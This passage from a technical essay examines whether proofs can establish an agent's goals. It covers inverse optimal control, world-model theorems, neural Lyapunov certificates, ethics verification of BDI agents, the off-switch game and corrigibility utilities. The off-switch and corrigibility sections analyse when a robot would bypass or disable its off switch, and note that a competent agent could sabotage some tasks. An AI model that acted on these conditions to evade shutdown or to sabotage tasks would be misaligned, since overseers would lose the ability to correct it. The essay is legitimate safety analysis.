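More data does not make the objective less ambiguous. Jin and colleagues prove that all objectives that reproduce the observed actions also produce the same actions as each other at every state in the affine hull of the observed states (the line through two points, the plane through three, and so on). For a system like the cart, exact observations at three states that don't lie on a line therefore determine every future action but leave the objective as ambiguous as before. An analyst can then predict the controller without knowing its true objective, as long as the dynamics and the planning horizon stay the same. In simulations, inferred objectives also gave accurate predictions for other horizons, even with noisy observations,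 so an analyst may not always need the true objective to predict well under changed conditions.

A deadline can make the cart's objectives distinguishable. If the run ends at time T, the extra term adds up to c(x(T)² − x(0)²), and the controller can affect x(T). But an unknown cost on the final position could cancel this term, so the analyst must also know how the agent values the end of the run. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) reports that recovering both the running cost on the state and the final cost is generally ill-posed without additional information, even if the control cost is known. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) gets a unique answer by restricting the final cost to a multiple of the running cost and requiring a certain numerical index to be positive. That uniqueness depends on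 the cost restriction as well as the data.

### What happens when the track changes

Changing the plant can also separate the objectives. Suppose the track stretches like elastic and carries the cart away from 0 at 0.4 m/s for every metre of distance, so that dx/dt = v + 0.4x, where v is now the speed relative to the track. Then 2xv is the rate of change of x² minus 0.8x², and the approach cost acts like 0.2x² + v² + u². The two optimal rules are now different:

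- rest cost: u = −1.97x − 2.22v
- approach cost: u = −1.37x − 1.94v

On the new track, a stationary cart one metre out pushes back with 1.97 newtons if it minimises the rest cost and 1.37 newtons if it minimises the approach cost. On the old track, the same proof of stability applied to both objectives, and years of watching the cart there would have given no evidence about which rule to expect on the new one.

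This assumes that the cart computes a new rule for the new track. A cart that kept applying the fixed rule u = −x − √3v would still converge, and it would pass Kalman's test as the optimal controller for (0.71x + v)² + u². An observer who assumed that it was optimising would have to conclude that its goal had changed, although only the track had changed. Behaviour under new conditions is therefore evidence about an agent's goal only if there is some reason to think that the agent re-optimises.

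### The good regulator theorem

Inverse optimal control ignores what is inside the controller. Other theorems show that a controller that performs well must contain some internal structure, usually a model of its surroundings. These theorems look more promising for the representational reading, which takes a goal to be something inside the agent that represents what it pursues.

The best-known result comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their set-up, the regulator's action and the system's state together determine an outcome, as a hunter's aim and a pheasant's flight determine whether the shot hits. They assume that the states have fixed probabilities, and call a regulator optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how much they vary.

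To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same state with actions that led to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action that led to the more common one, so it wouldn't be optimal. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state, and the simplest optimal regulator takes only one action in each state. Its actions are a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

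The good regulator theorem defines a model of a system so broadly that almost anything qualifies. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator that takes the same action in every state would count too. Wentworth also notes that the proof assumes the regulator sees the state directly. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex.

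The choice of entropy is a bigger problem for claims about values. Conant and Ashby first define good regulation as keeping the outcome within a set of good outcomes, but their theorem uses low entropy instead. If the possible outcomes are "hit" and "miss", a hunter who always misses produces outcomes with zero entropy and counts as as good a regulator as one who never misses. We therefore can't use the theorem to infer a regulator's goal, because its criterion doesn't distinguish reliable success from reliable failure.

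### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1976), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, make much stronger assumptions, which let them prove something specific about the controller's structure. They assume that the plant is linear and that its disturbances and targets belong to a known family, such as constants or sine waves of a given frequency. The controller must keep the closed loop stable and drive the error to zero for the whole family, even if the plant's parameters change slightly. They prove that any such controller must use the error as feedback and contain a mechanism that can generate the same family of signals.

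For example, if the original cart is on a slope that pushes it with a constant force of 0.2 newtons, the usual rule brings it to rest at x = 0.2, where the motor balances the slope. A fixed counterforce of 0.2 newtons would cancel only this slope. The standard solution is to add an integrator, a variable z that accumulates the error over time (dz/dt = x), and use the rule u = −x − √3v − 0.5z. The cart can now rest only at x = 0, where z stops changing. Once it rests there, 0.5z equals 0.2, so the controller has in effect measured the slope. An integrator can hold any constant, so it serves as the model of constant disturbances. On a swaying ship, the controller would need an oscillator at the frequency of the sway.

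An integrator in a controller constrains what the controller's goal could be a little. An engineer who finds one fed with x can infer that the closed loop, if it settles, settles at x = 0. But x is a sensor signal, so the engineer still can't tell from the integrator whether a thermostat's goal concerns the temperature of the room or the reading on the sensor.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop most of these assumptions but let an observer supply the goal. The observer picks a "good set" of states, and the agent is a good regulator if the agent and its environment together have a non-empty invariant set inside the good set. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that the invariant set pairs with that internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that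 the set is invariant exactly when these beliefs update consistently as sensor signals arrive. In their discrete, deterministic setting, proving that a controller keeps the system in a safe set therefore also proves that an observer can describe the controller as an agent whose beliefs and actions serve a goal.

The description may be trivial, since, as they point out, even a doorstop qualifies, with a single belief that never changes. The observer also chooses the goal, and any larger good set would work as well. For example, one observer can say that the thermostat is keeping the occupants comfortable, and another that it is keeping the pipes from freezing.

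### Agents that can pursue many goals

Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem requires the regulator to have a more substantial model because it may face many different tasks. The regulator receives some information, stores a summary of it, and learns only later which task it faces. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states, given this information, would change the best action in at least one task. Then the most compact summary that still allows the regulator to act optimally is equivalent to those probabilities.

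Richens and colleagues prove something similar for agents that take a goal as an input. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and with transition probabilities that never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. They also assume the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

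Suppose somebody wants to know how often a door opens when such a robot pushes it. They offer the robot a choice of two goals. It can take action A first and then have the door open at most r times in 100 pushes, or take action B first and have it open more than r times. A competent robot goes for the likelier option, and its first action shows which one that is. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the robot switches from B to A when r is about 70. Repeating this for every transition recovers the whole world model from the robot's choices alone. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

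√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 for goals with up to 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for goals with up to 10,001. An agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step need not have learned the probabilities, and its policy gives no useful bound on them.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth the agent could handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of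 their environment. For agents that act partly at random, the extension requires δ to be below one half.

This is a much stronger result than Conant and Ashby's, but it doesn't reveal the agent's goal either. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. The person who runs the procedure supplies every goal. The theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. As Richens and colleagues note, an accurate model can help an agent achieve any well-defined objective, so finding one is no evidence that the agent's objective is good.

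The competence condition is a claim about the agent's goals, since it requires the agent to pursue any goal it is given. The theorem assumes this condition, which is weaker than it may sound. With δ = 0.1, an agent could still meet it while deliberately sabotaging one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise complete. The goals also specify only which states to reach and which actions to take, and in what order, so a robot sent to the kitchen achieves its goal even if it breaks a window on the way.

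The theorem may be more useful for improving the plant model. People checking a proof may lack the accurate world model that a capable AI has, which Richens and colleagues suggest extracting from the agent. Even their small test environment has 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, and they call for more scalable algorithms. An extracted model could make a proof about the agent's behaviour more accurate, but someone would still have to choose which behaviour to prove.

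## Computer-checked and statistical certificates for trained controllers

The cart's rule had only two coefficients, so completing the square was enough to prove that V falls in every state. A neural network doing the same job might have hundreds of adjustable numbers, or *weights*, too many for anyone to do the algebra by hand. Engineers instead train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov or barrier function and use a program called a solver to check the conditions. If the solver succeeds, the result is the same kind of proof as for the cart.

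### The learner-verifier loop

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together for systems that move in discrete steps. V must be lower after each step than before it. Training both networks from random weights often fails, so they first teach the controller to imitate the optimal rule for a linear approximation of the plant, and then fit V to that controller. After that, the main loop begins:

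1. Sample states and adjust both networks to reduce a penalty, which is positive wherever V fails to fall by a set margin.
2. Every tenth pass, start from random states, climb towards those where V rises most, and add any violations to the training data.
3. When this round of training ends, give both networks to a solver, which searches the whole region for a state where V does not fall.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the data and train again. If it proves that none exists, stop.

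Step 2 takes little computation but proves nothing, since a violation may lie between the sampled states. The proof comes from step 3, where the solver replaces the plant's curved equations with straight-line upper and lower bounds. This makes the verifier *sound*, meaning it never passes a pair of networks that fails, but not *complete*, meaning it may reject a pair that works.

Even if V falls everywhere in the region, the system might step out of it into unchecked states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of V in a band just outside the region, wide enough to contain every such step. As with the cart and the wall, the states below that value form an invariant set, and the system approaches its target from any of them.

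The loop is the same for a barrier function, but the conditions differ. In either case the loop may never end. In one of five runs with one type of Lyapunov network, Ledesma Martin and Pauli failed to certify a pendulum within their 15-minute limit.

### How a solver covers every state

A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories*, or SMT, decides whether any values of some variables satisfy a formula. To prove that V always falls, engineers use it to search for a state where V does not fall. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible outcomes. "Unsat" means that no such state exists, which proves the condition. "Sat" means that one does, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. The solver may also run out of time, or return "δ-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution and neither proves nor refutes the original condition.

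The solver dReal, which can return δ-sat, is popular for this work because it handles sines and the smooth activation functions in many neural networks. It computes the range of each expression over a box of states and discards boxes that can't contain a violation. The user must specify a bounded region because, as *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) explains, the unbounded problem is undecidable for such functions.

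Numerical error can also hide the signs of V and its rate of change near the target, where both approach zero. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target from the solver's search and cover it with a separate proof based on a linear approximation. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, instead add a quadratic term to V, chosen so that V must fall near the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave such a ball unchecked and acknowledge that they therefore don't establish convergence all the way to the target.

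Other solvers exploit the structure of the network. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a controller with two such neurons, which converts a position x between −1 and 1 into a force

u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose the specification is that u never exceeds 1.5 newtons. *Interval bound propagation* pushes the range of x through the network one layer at a time:

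- before ReLU: x + 1 is between 0 and 2, and x is between −1 and 1
- after ReLU: the first neuron is between 0 and 2, and the second is between 0 and 1
- output: u is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2

This range is correct but too wide to prove the specification. The upper limit of 2 would require the first neuron to be at its maximum while the second is at its minimum, which can't happen because both depend on the same x. The true range of u is 0 to 1.

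*Branch and bound* splits the range of inputs and tries again on each piece. For x between −1 and 0, the second neuron is zero and the method gives u between 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, the upper limit on u is still 2, but splitting that half at 0.5 lowers the limit to 1.5 on each piece. All three pieces now satisfy the specification, so the proof is complete.

*Linear bound propagation* gives a better bound without splitting. It tracks how each quantity depends on x by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. Since ReLU(x) is at least x, u is at most (x + 1) − x = 1. Using zero as the lower line would give only u ≤ x + 1 ≤ 2, so the leading tools search for good slopes as well as good splits.

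*Mixed-integer programming* describes the ReLU exactly by adding a switch a that is either 0 or 1. For the second neuron, whose output is z, the constraints are x = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ a and 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 − a. If a is 1, then s is 0 and z equals x, and if a is 0, then z is 0. The first neuron needs no switch because x + 1 is never negative here. In larger networks, each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, although good bounds eliminate many of them.

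To check a Lyapunov condition, engineers combine the controller, the plant model and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next, into a single computation. The solver then bounds the change in V the same way it bounded u.

### Certified systems and their size

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested their method on an inverted pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular velocity. The controller had 177 weights, and the most successful type of Lyapunov network had 342. In all five runs, the solver proved that V falls throughout a square of area 576 (in radians times radians per second), apart from the small excluded ball. The certified invariant set inside the square had an average area of 132. They then extended the check outwards without retraining, which increased the average to 821. The whole process took just over four minutes on a desktop processor.

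For a vehicle following a circular path, also with two state variables, the same type of network gave an average certified area of 24 after extension, while a plain quadratic V like the cart's gave 56. The neural certificate was no improvement here, although it had been much better for the pendulum.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) bound every state the closed loop could reach over a fixed number of steps, without using a Lyapunov function. They then check that the system reaches a goal set and avoids forbidden states. Their benchmarks come from the 2025 ARCH-COMP, a verification competition that includes systems with neural controllers, and they converted the plants to discrete time. Eight of the 12 benchmark specifications were true, and their tool certified six of those. The largest systems it certified have six state variables. Of these, an adaptive cruise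 controller took half a second over 50 steps, and an attitude controller took 3.5 seconds over 30. A navigation problem with only four variables took over 14 minutes.

None of the six tools in the comparison certified a 12-variable quadrotor, and some didn't support it. The paper's own tool encloses the reachable states in a box at each step, and if the set of states rotates, the box has to include corners that contain no reachable states. This excess carries over to the next step and accumulates. The guarantees also end with the last step, whereas those based on an invariant set have no time limit.

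The control problems in the latest round of the main competition for neural network verification were also small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. But one set of control problems uses a network of only 275 parameters and a six-variable state. Another, on safety certificates, has two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12 problems in that set, proving six and refuting six.

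Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the property concerns only a small neighbourhood of inputs. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems about whether slight changes to one image could alter its label. A safety certificate must hold over the whole state space under consideration, which is a much larger set.

Extra state variables also make training harder. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) explains part of the reason. As the number of variables grows, the states from which a system converges become a vanishing fraction of the box around them, so random samples almost always miss them. For example, a disc fills 79 per cent of the square around it, while a 12-dimensional ball fills 0.03 per cent of its box.

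Language models can help find certificates. Cao and colleagues had one propose formulas for Lyapunov and barrier functions and, where needed, controllers. SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean then checked the conditions, and failures went back to the model. The method verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, including 22 that SMT solvers alone could not resolve for the same certificates. In one example, an SMT solver timed out on a condition containing a cosine, and an AI agent proved it in Lean on the third attempt. A language model's mistakes don't undermine such a proof, because Lean checks every step.

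Most neural-network verifiers offer no such independent check. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, eight gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and another leading tool had 94. The second-placed tool, built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, had no incorrect answers. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A proof also may not hold for the deployed network because many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

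### Statistical certificates

Random sampling can replace the exhaustive search if engineers accept a weaker conclusion. If at least one state in 1,000 violated the condition, the chance of drawing N states independently and finding no violation would be at most 0.999 to the power N, which falls below 0.0001 at N = 9,206. After that many draws without a violation, engineers can say with 99.99 per cent confidence that fewer than one state in 1,000 violates the condition. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes the method attractive for large systems.

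"One in 1,000" refers to the distribution the engineers sampled from. Suppose a car's controller fails only within 1 cm/s of the car's top speed of 30 m/s. If the engineers sample speeds uniformly, one draw in 3,000 lands in that range, and all 9,206 draws miss it about 5 per cent of the time. Even if they find no failure and their statement is true, a driver who holds the accelerator down may spend most of a journey in that range.

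A shift in distribution weakens the certificate by at most the *total variation distance* δ between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If fewer than 0.1 per cent of states are bad under the sampling distribution, fewer than 0.1 per cent plus δ are bad under the new one. With δ = 0.05, the limit rises to 5.1 per cent. For the driver at top speed, δ is close to 1 and the certificate is useless. Controllers make such shifts likely because they steer the system towards particular states.

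In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) try to bound the largest value of dV/dt instead of the fraction of states where V fails to fall. They run many noisy searches that climb towards states where dV/dt is highest, divide the results into blocks, and keep the maximum from each block. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, they fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima and calculate a confidence bound for that limit. If the bound is below zero, they accept that V falls throughout the region. A separate proof must cover the states nearest the target.

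They applied this method to a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence level of 99.99 per cent. That is far more than the six variables above, but the results are not directly comparable because their Lyapunov function was a combination of simple formulas, not a neural network. The confidence level also assumes that the searches settle into a particular random distribution, that the blocks are large enough, and that dV/dt has isolated peaks without plateaus.

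If the joint distribution of the samples is within δ of the assumed one, the stated probability falls by at most δ. With a δ of 0.05, 99.99 per cent could fall to 94.99. Zanotta and colleagues point out that finite runs generally can't establish how small δ is without further analysis of the search, and they call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". There could still be a violation at a narrow peak that no search finds.

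In the earlier proofs about random disturbances, the probability comes from noise in the plant model, not from sampling states. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, use an SMT solver to check a condition of the type used in those proofs for a neural V, and their bound covers all future time, not just a fixed number of steps. The solver covers every state in the region, so sampling more states would not raise the probability.

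### What the certificate covers

A solver's proof applies only to the weights it was given. Suppose further training changes the two-neuron controller to u = ReLU(1.6x + 1) − ReLU(x). Only one weight has changed, but at x = 1 the force is now 1.6 newtons, which breaks the 1.5-newton limit. The old certificate therefore doesn't cover a retrained network, which must be checked again. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's loop, the solver rechecks the entire region after every round of training, because an adjustment that repairs one state can break another. Some tools can certify a range of weights at once, but the retrained weights must stay within that range.

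The proof also applies to only one plant model, as the braking car's did. Hu and colleagues estimate their plant model from recorded data, assuming that the true equations combine functions from a list they chose in advance. In one of the competition's control benchmarks, the plant model is a small neural network trained to approximate a drone. Kushwaha and Biron consider it an open problem in safe reinforcement learning whether learned Lyapunov certificates remain valid under approximation and distribution shift.

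Finally, the proof covers one written property. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and the limited range of properties that people can express among the current challenges in verifying neural networks. The competition's new, more flexible specification language can describe nonlinear conditions and relations between several networks, but the user must still write the property as a formula about the computation's numerical inputs or outputs.

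Nobody can state "this agent pursues goals people endorse, including in situations it has not yet met" in the form the solver needs. The pendulum's variables are an angle and a velocity, which don't represent goals, and no agreed inequality defines endorsement. There is no plant model for the situations the agent has not met, and nobody has specified the region for the solver to search. An engineer could add another network that scores how much people would approve of each outcome and ask for a proof that the score stays high, but that proof would not establish that people would approve.

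## Proofs about agents whose goals are written down

Some agents, unlike the pendulum, have variables that stand for goals. If a programmer stores an agent's goals as data that the agent reads whenever it acts, a proof can refer to those goals directly.

### Programs with beliefs, goals and plans

Many of these agents follow the *belief-desire-intention* model, or BDI. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. For example, an aircraft's plan might be to follow its route when its goal is to complete its mission and it believes that all is well.

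Engineers verify such programs by *model checking*, an exhaustive search through everything the program could do. Wherever the next step depends on the outside world, the search tries every possibility the engineers have allowed. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that the model checker AJPF works on the same code the agent will later run, so there is no simplified copy that could differ from the program. Engineers write the properties they want to check in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and use an operator B for "the agent believes". They could check, for instance, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination.

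The representational reading of "the agent has goal G" is easiest to apply to BDI agents. The goal is an entry in the program's data, and the code that selects plans looks it up, so anyone who reads the program can confirm that the agent represents the goal and acts on it.

### An aircraft that ranks its options

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified that an agent flying an unmanned aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". An earlier version of this work, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the prototype. The agent normally uses plans that comply with the rules of the air. If none applies or all have failed, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. A policy ranks the concerns by how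 serious they are. The agent picks the plan whose worst violation is the least serious, using the number of violations to break ties.

In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. Turning left may damage the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right may damage the aircraft and hit a member of staff, and going straight may hit a manned aircraft. The policy ranks harm to the aircraft itself as least serious, then harm to airport hardware, then to people, then to manned aircraft, so the agent turns left.

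The formal verification used another scenario, in which an intruder approaches head-on and keeps coming after the agent has turned right, as the rules require. The planner offers three plans:

- turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft
- make an emergency landing, which risks collisions with an aircraft and with objects on the ground, and breaks a rule against flying below 500 feet

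Writing φ4 for "do not collide with aircraft", one of the properties that Dennis and colleagues checked is

□(B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]))

The box means "always". The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates φ4, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates φ4. They checked a similar property for each of the other three concerns, letting the intruder appear or disappear at any moment. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

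The four properties together show that the agent never commits a grave violation while an untried plan has only milder ones, but not that it always picks the best plan. For example, once turning left has failed, both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft. An agent that then chose the emergency landing would pass all four checks, even though returning to base violates fewer concerns. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can prove that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

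No check of this kind would catch a bad ranking. The printed code for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and it could still be proved to follow its policy.

### The house that would not evacuate

Eight years later, two of the same researchers, Dennis and Fisher, described a real case of this problem in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). They had programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The home could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The researchers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value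 of −1, because lights use electricity.

In the model, the home did not evacuate anybody when a fire broke out at night. People could leave only if they could see, and they could see only if the lights were on. Turning on the lights, a bad consequence worth −1, was therefore the means to evacuation, a good one worth +10, and the principle forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The program followed its written ethics correctly, but Dennis and Fisher had not noticed what those ethics implied. They think many people asked to approve the rules would have missed it too. The team could not agree on how to fix the model.

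They conclude that engineers should also check specific scenarios in which the right answer is clear. The home, for example, should always evacuate in a fire, whatever the time of day. They also checked that the aircraft would make an emergency landing on a public road only if no empty field was available. These checks can reveal a mistake in the written values, but only in scenarios that somebody thinks to write down.

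### Rules for social and legal norms

More recent work lets people other than programmers write the rules. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a language for such norms, known as SLEEC, that lawyers, ethicists and care workers can read. Each rule says what the agent must do when something happens, and "unless" clauses list the exceptions. Two of their rules for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home amount to this:

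- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by minute 3, and the second forbids any call before minute 4. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool for finding such problems, calls this a *situational conflict*, meaning that the rules are usually compatible, but in some possible situation the robot cannot obey both.

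*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) finds conflicts by translating the rules into logic and using a solver to search for a timeline of events that obeys all of them. The rules conflict if a situation can arise after which no such timeline exists. The same technique finds redundant rules, rules that stop the robot doing its job, and sets of rules that still allow something the stakeholders want to prevent. In nine case studies with 233 rules, it found 62 problems.

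The care robot's rules had a more serious problem than the conflict. An unconscious person can't assent, so the second rule would forbid the robot to call for help when the user needed it most. Calinescu and colleagues repaired the rule by forbidding the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent, and by shortening the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the smoke alarm's deadline. But the repaired rule allows the robot to override a clear refusal after 61 seconds, and a solver won't report this unless somebody has listed it as a concern.

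The repair also requires the robot to determine whether the user is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to detect a reply. A proof that the robot obeys the rule then depends on the network correctly detecting whether the user is responsive.

Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check a model of the robot's design against them. In one example, the check showed that a robot would call for help too late if it finished fetching ingredients before dealing with a fall. For agents that learn their behaviour, Calinescu and colleagues propose training on examples of obeying and breaking the rules, and enforcing the rules at run time. The enforcement works much like a safety filter, and we learn equally little from it about what the agent would do without it.

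### The off-switch game

A BDI program's goals are entries in a particular piece of code. Theorists often work with a more abstract agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, according to a utility function that gives every outcome a number. They can then prove what an agent with a given utility function would do, regardless of how it works inside.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when such an agent would let a person switch it off. A robot can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the off switch. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.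 If the person knows which is true and always chooses correctly, the expected values are

- act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switch itself off: 0
- defer: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is best because the person will block the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

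But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability p in either case, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10(1 − p) − 0.2 × 20p = 8 − 12p. This is more than 4, the value of acting, only if p is below one third. If the person errs half the time, deferring is worth only 2, so the robot bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

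The robot also becomes less willing to defer as it grows more confident. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent instead of 20, it defers only to a person who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain defers only to somebody who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's preferences by machine learning, and warns against using models that don't account for their own uncertainty. But a robot made as unsure as possible would be of little use. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

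The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the utility only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The theorem also assumes the robot's most desirable property, that it wants to maximise the person's utility. It shows how an agent with that goal would treat its off switch, but not how to tell whether a particular agent has that goal.

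### Agents that accept correction by design

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction from people. Under the usual definition, from Soares and colleagues (2015), a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from shutting it down, does not try to cause its own shutdown, ensures that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its ordinary task. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that provably meet all five conditions, but it also reports a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than one would like.

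Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward function can secure all five across a class of environments where the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward, and where the reward mistakenly favours some catastrophes. The proposed solution is a utility with five separate components:

1. *Deference*: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting directly or switching itself off.
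2. *Switch access*: a penalty for any expected change in whether the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution*: a penalty for changing how well a range of other objectives could still be met.
5. *Task*: the usefulness of what the agent does.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights that fall steeply enough for the safety components to dominate. In the off-switch example, where the task is worth between −20 and +20, weights of 120, 100, 60, 50 and 1 are enough if any irreversible step incurs the full caution penalty of 1. Switch access never favours acting, because acting disables the switch in this game. Waiting instead of acting gains 240 from the first component. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can favour acting by at most 120 + 50 + 40 = 210, so the agent waits.

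This result is more robust than the off-switch theorem because it doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or on how often the person errs. It also follows more directly from its assumptions, since the first component rewards waiting. With a person who errs half the time, the agent still defers, and the expected benefit is 2 instead of 4. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent in general. The theorem shows that people gain on balance from this design only under certain assumptions, including that the overseer presses the switch whenever the evidence suggests that the action would do more harm than good.

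In practice, a developer would have to train networks to estimate the components. Nayebi's second theorem covers this case by bounding the chance that the agent acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible. The bound is C(e + 4m), where e is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible, m is the largest error in the learned utility, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, C is one sixth. If the agent plans perfectly, keeping the failure probability to at most 1 per cent requires m to be at most 0.015, on a scale where deference alone can add or subtract 120. Increasing the weights widens the gaps but also magnifies the errors in the learned components.

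Nayebi describes these errors in the abstract as mean-squared errors, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error in any history. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in rare cases. Nayebi treats learning the components accurately as an ordinary machine-learning problem, so much of the difficulty remains in that step.

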